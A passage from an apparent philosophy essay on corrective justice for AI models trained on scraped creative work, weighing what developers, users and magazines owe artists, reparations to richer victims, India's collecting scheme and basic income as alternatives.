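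Now suppose a magazine saves 100,000 a year by using an image generator trained on scraped work instead of hiring illustrators. If a licensed generator would have cost it 1,000 more a year, because the developer had to cover its licence fees, the magazine would still have saved 99,000. It therefore gains only 1,000 a year from the lack of permission. If the licensed generator would have been released a year later, the magazine's gain in the first year is the full 100,000. Comparing the scraped generator with a licensed one reduces the magazine's gain as well as the illustrators' loss, so the sceptic's argument protects users as well as developers.

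A woman who uses a free generator for her son's birthday invitations has gained so little from the scraping that the gain would cost more to collect than it is worth. The magazine is more likely to owe something, especially if it knows that the artists object. Unlike the neighbour with the ring, it chooses to renew its subscription every year. Even so, it shouldn't have to give up more than it gained. Butt thinks it unfair to leave heirs with a net debt for a wrong they didn't commit, and it seems unfair to do that to customers too.

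Butt's principle gives Goldstein and Salib a partial answer to the complaint about taxpayers. If AI makes nearly everything cheaper, most taxpayers benefit from it, so taxing them is less like billing strangers. But income tax depends on what people earn, not on what they gained from a wrong. The nurse may pay more than a marketing firm that uses the generator all day and reports no profit.

Money is also easier to pass on than an apology. Butt imagines that you damage his car and he then tells you he has transferred his claim to his neighbour. You could pay her for the damage, but it isn't clear what apologising to her would mean. Similarly, India's collecting body could accept a developer's money on behalf of authors, but not an apology.

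### When the victim is richer

On most accounts of corrective justice, a wrongdoer owes redress even to someone much richer. *Reparations to the Privileged?*, an article in the *Journal of Applied Philosophy*, argues that most theories of reparations likewise require a worse-off group to pay a better-off group that it once seriously wronged, and that the theories which avoid this problem do so by severely limiting reparations in general.

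The same can happen with AI. Suppose two unemployed programmers train a small model on pirated copies of the best-selling author's novels and earn 20,000 between them. A licence would have cost 5,000. Under corrective justice, they seem to owe her 5,000, although she would hardly notice it and they need it for rent.

The programmers do seem to owe her something, even though she is richer than they are. If people owed nothing to those richer than themselves, the programmers could go on copying every successful author in the country, and a start-up deep in debt could copy from almost anyone. The programmers can now stop selling the model, delete the copies and apologise, which would respond to the wrong better than 5,000 would. The money can wait until they can afford it, just as the Minnesota judges thought a starving man should pay for his food when he could. Only she can decide to let them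 off.

This answer works less well when the sum is ruinous. At the American maximum of $150,000 a book, the programmers might never get out of debt, though the author lost at most a licence fee. India's plan could also regularly move money from the poor to the rich. It sets no minimum revenue, so a struggling start-up would have to contribute, and the Cyril Shroff Centre expects the largest sums to go to big publishers and production companies. A revenue threshold would help, and India's electronics ministry has suggested one. But a threshold is easier to justify for a tax than for a debt, since people still owe their debts when they earn little.

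### When nobody pays the victim

A basic income has the opposite problem. Suppose two authors each earn 500,000. One developer paid the first author 5,000 for a licence, and another copied the second author's books without asking. Each author pays 94,000 more in tax than they receive, which is reasonable if rich people should support poor ones. But the second author never gets the 5,000, and nobody admits she should have had it. Someone who considers only how well off people are will find this hard to care about, because she is rich. The illustrator is not rich, and a basic income leaves her without her fee too.

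A basic income funded by taxes also leaves a developer that copied work without permission better off than one that paid for it. If the second developer spent 50 million on licences and both pay tax at the same rates, the first can spend the 50 million it saved on computers or lower prices. The government could remove that advantage and discourage others by fining the first developer 50 million and putting the money towards everyone's basic income. But the creators whose work was copied would get no more than anyone else, and they would have the same complaint as a woman whose stolen bag was recovered by the police, then sold and the money shared equally among the city's residents.

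A follower of Rawls can support both a generous basic income and a duty to pay for what one takes. The illustrator would then get her 1,000 from taxpayers because she is poor, and her 50 from the developer because it used her pictures without asking.
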